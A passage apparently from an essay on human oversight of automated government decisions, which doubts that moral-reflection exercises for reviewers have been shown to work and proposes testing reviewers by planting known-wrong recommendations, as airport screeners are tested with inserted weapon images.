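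The evidence that these exercises improve oversight is weak so far. Crafa and Scantamburlo, who moderated the sessions themselves, describe the pilots as a preliminary assessment. Participants discussed an imagined application and had time set aside for reflection, whereas people overseeing a real system may have to check dozens of files a day under pressure from a manager. The exercises could make people better at noticing and judging harms without giving them more power to act on what they notice. Taylor's letter suggests that she could already see what was wrong with Robodebt without such help.

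A stronger test would be fairly easy to run. Airports check their security staff by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage. An agency could similarly mix recommendations it knows to be wrong in with the real ones, and make sure the wrong ones never take effect. It could give half its reviewers moral exercises and, separately, give half of them more time. It could then count how many wrong recommendations the reviewers in each group stopped and how many sound ones they blocked.
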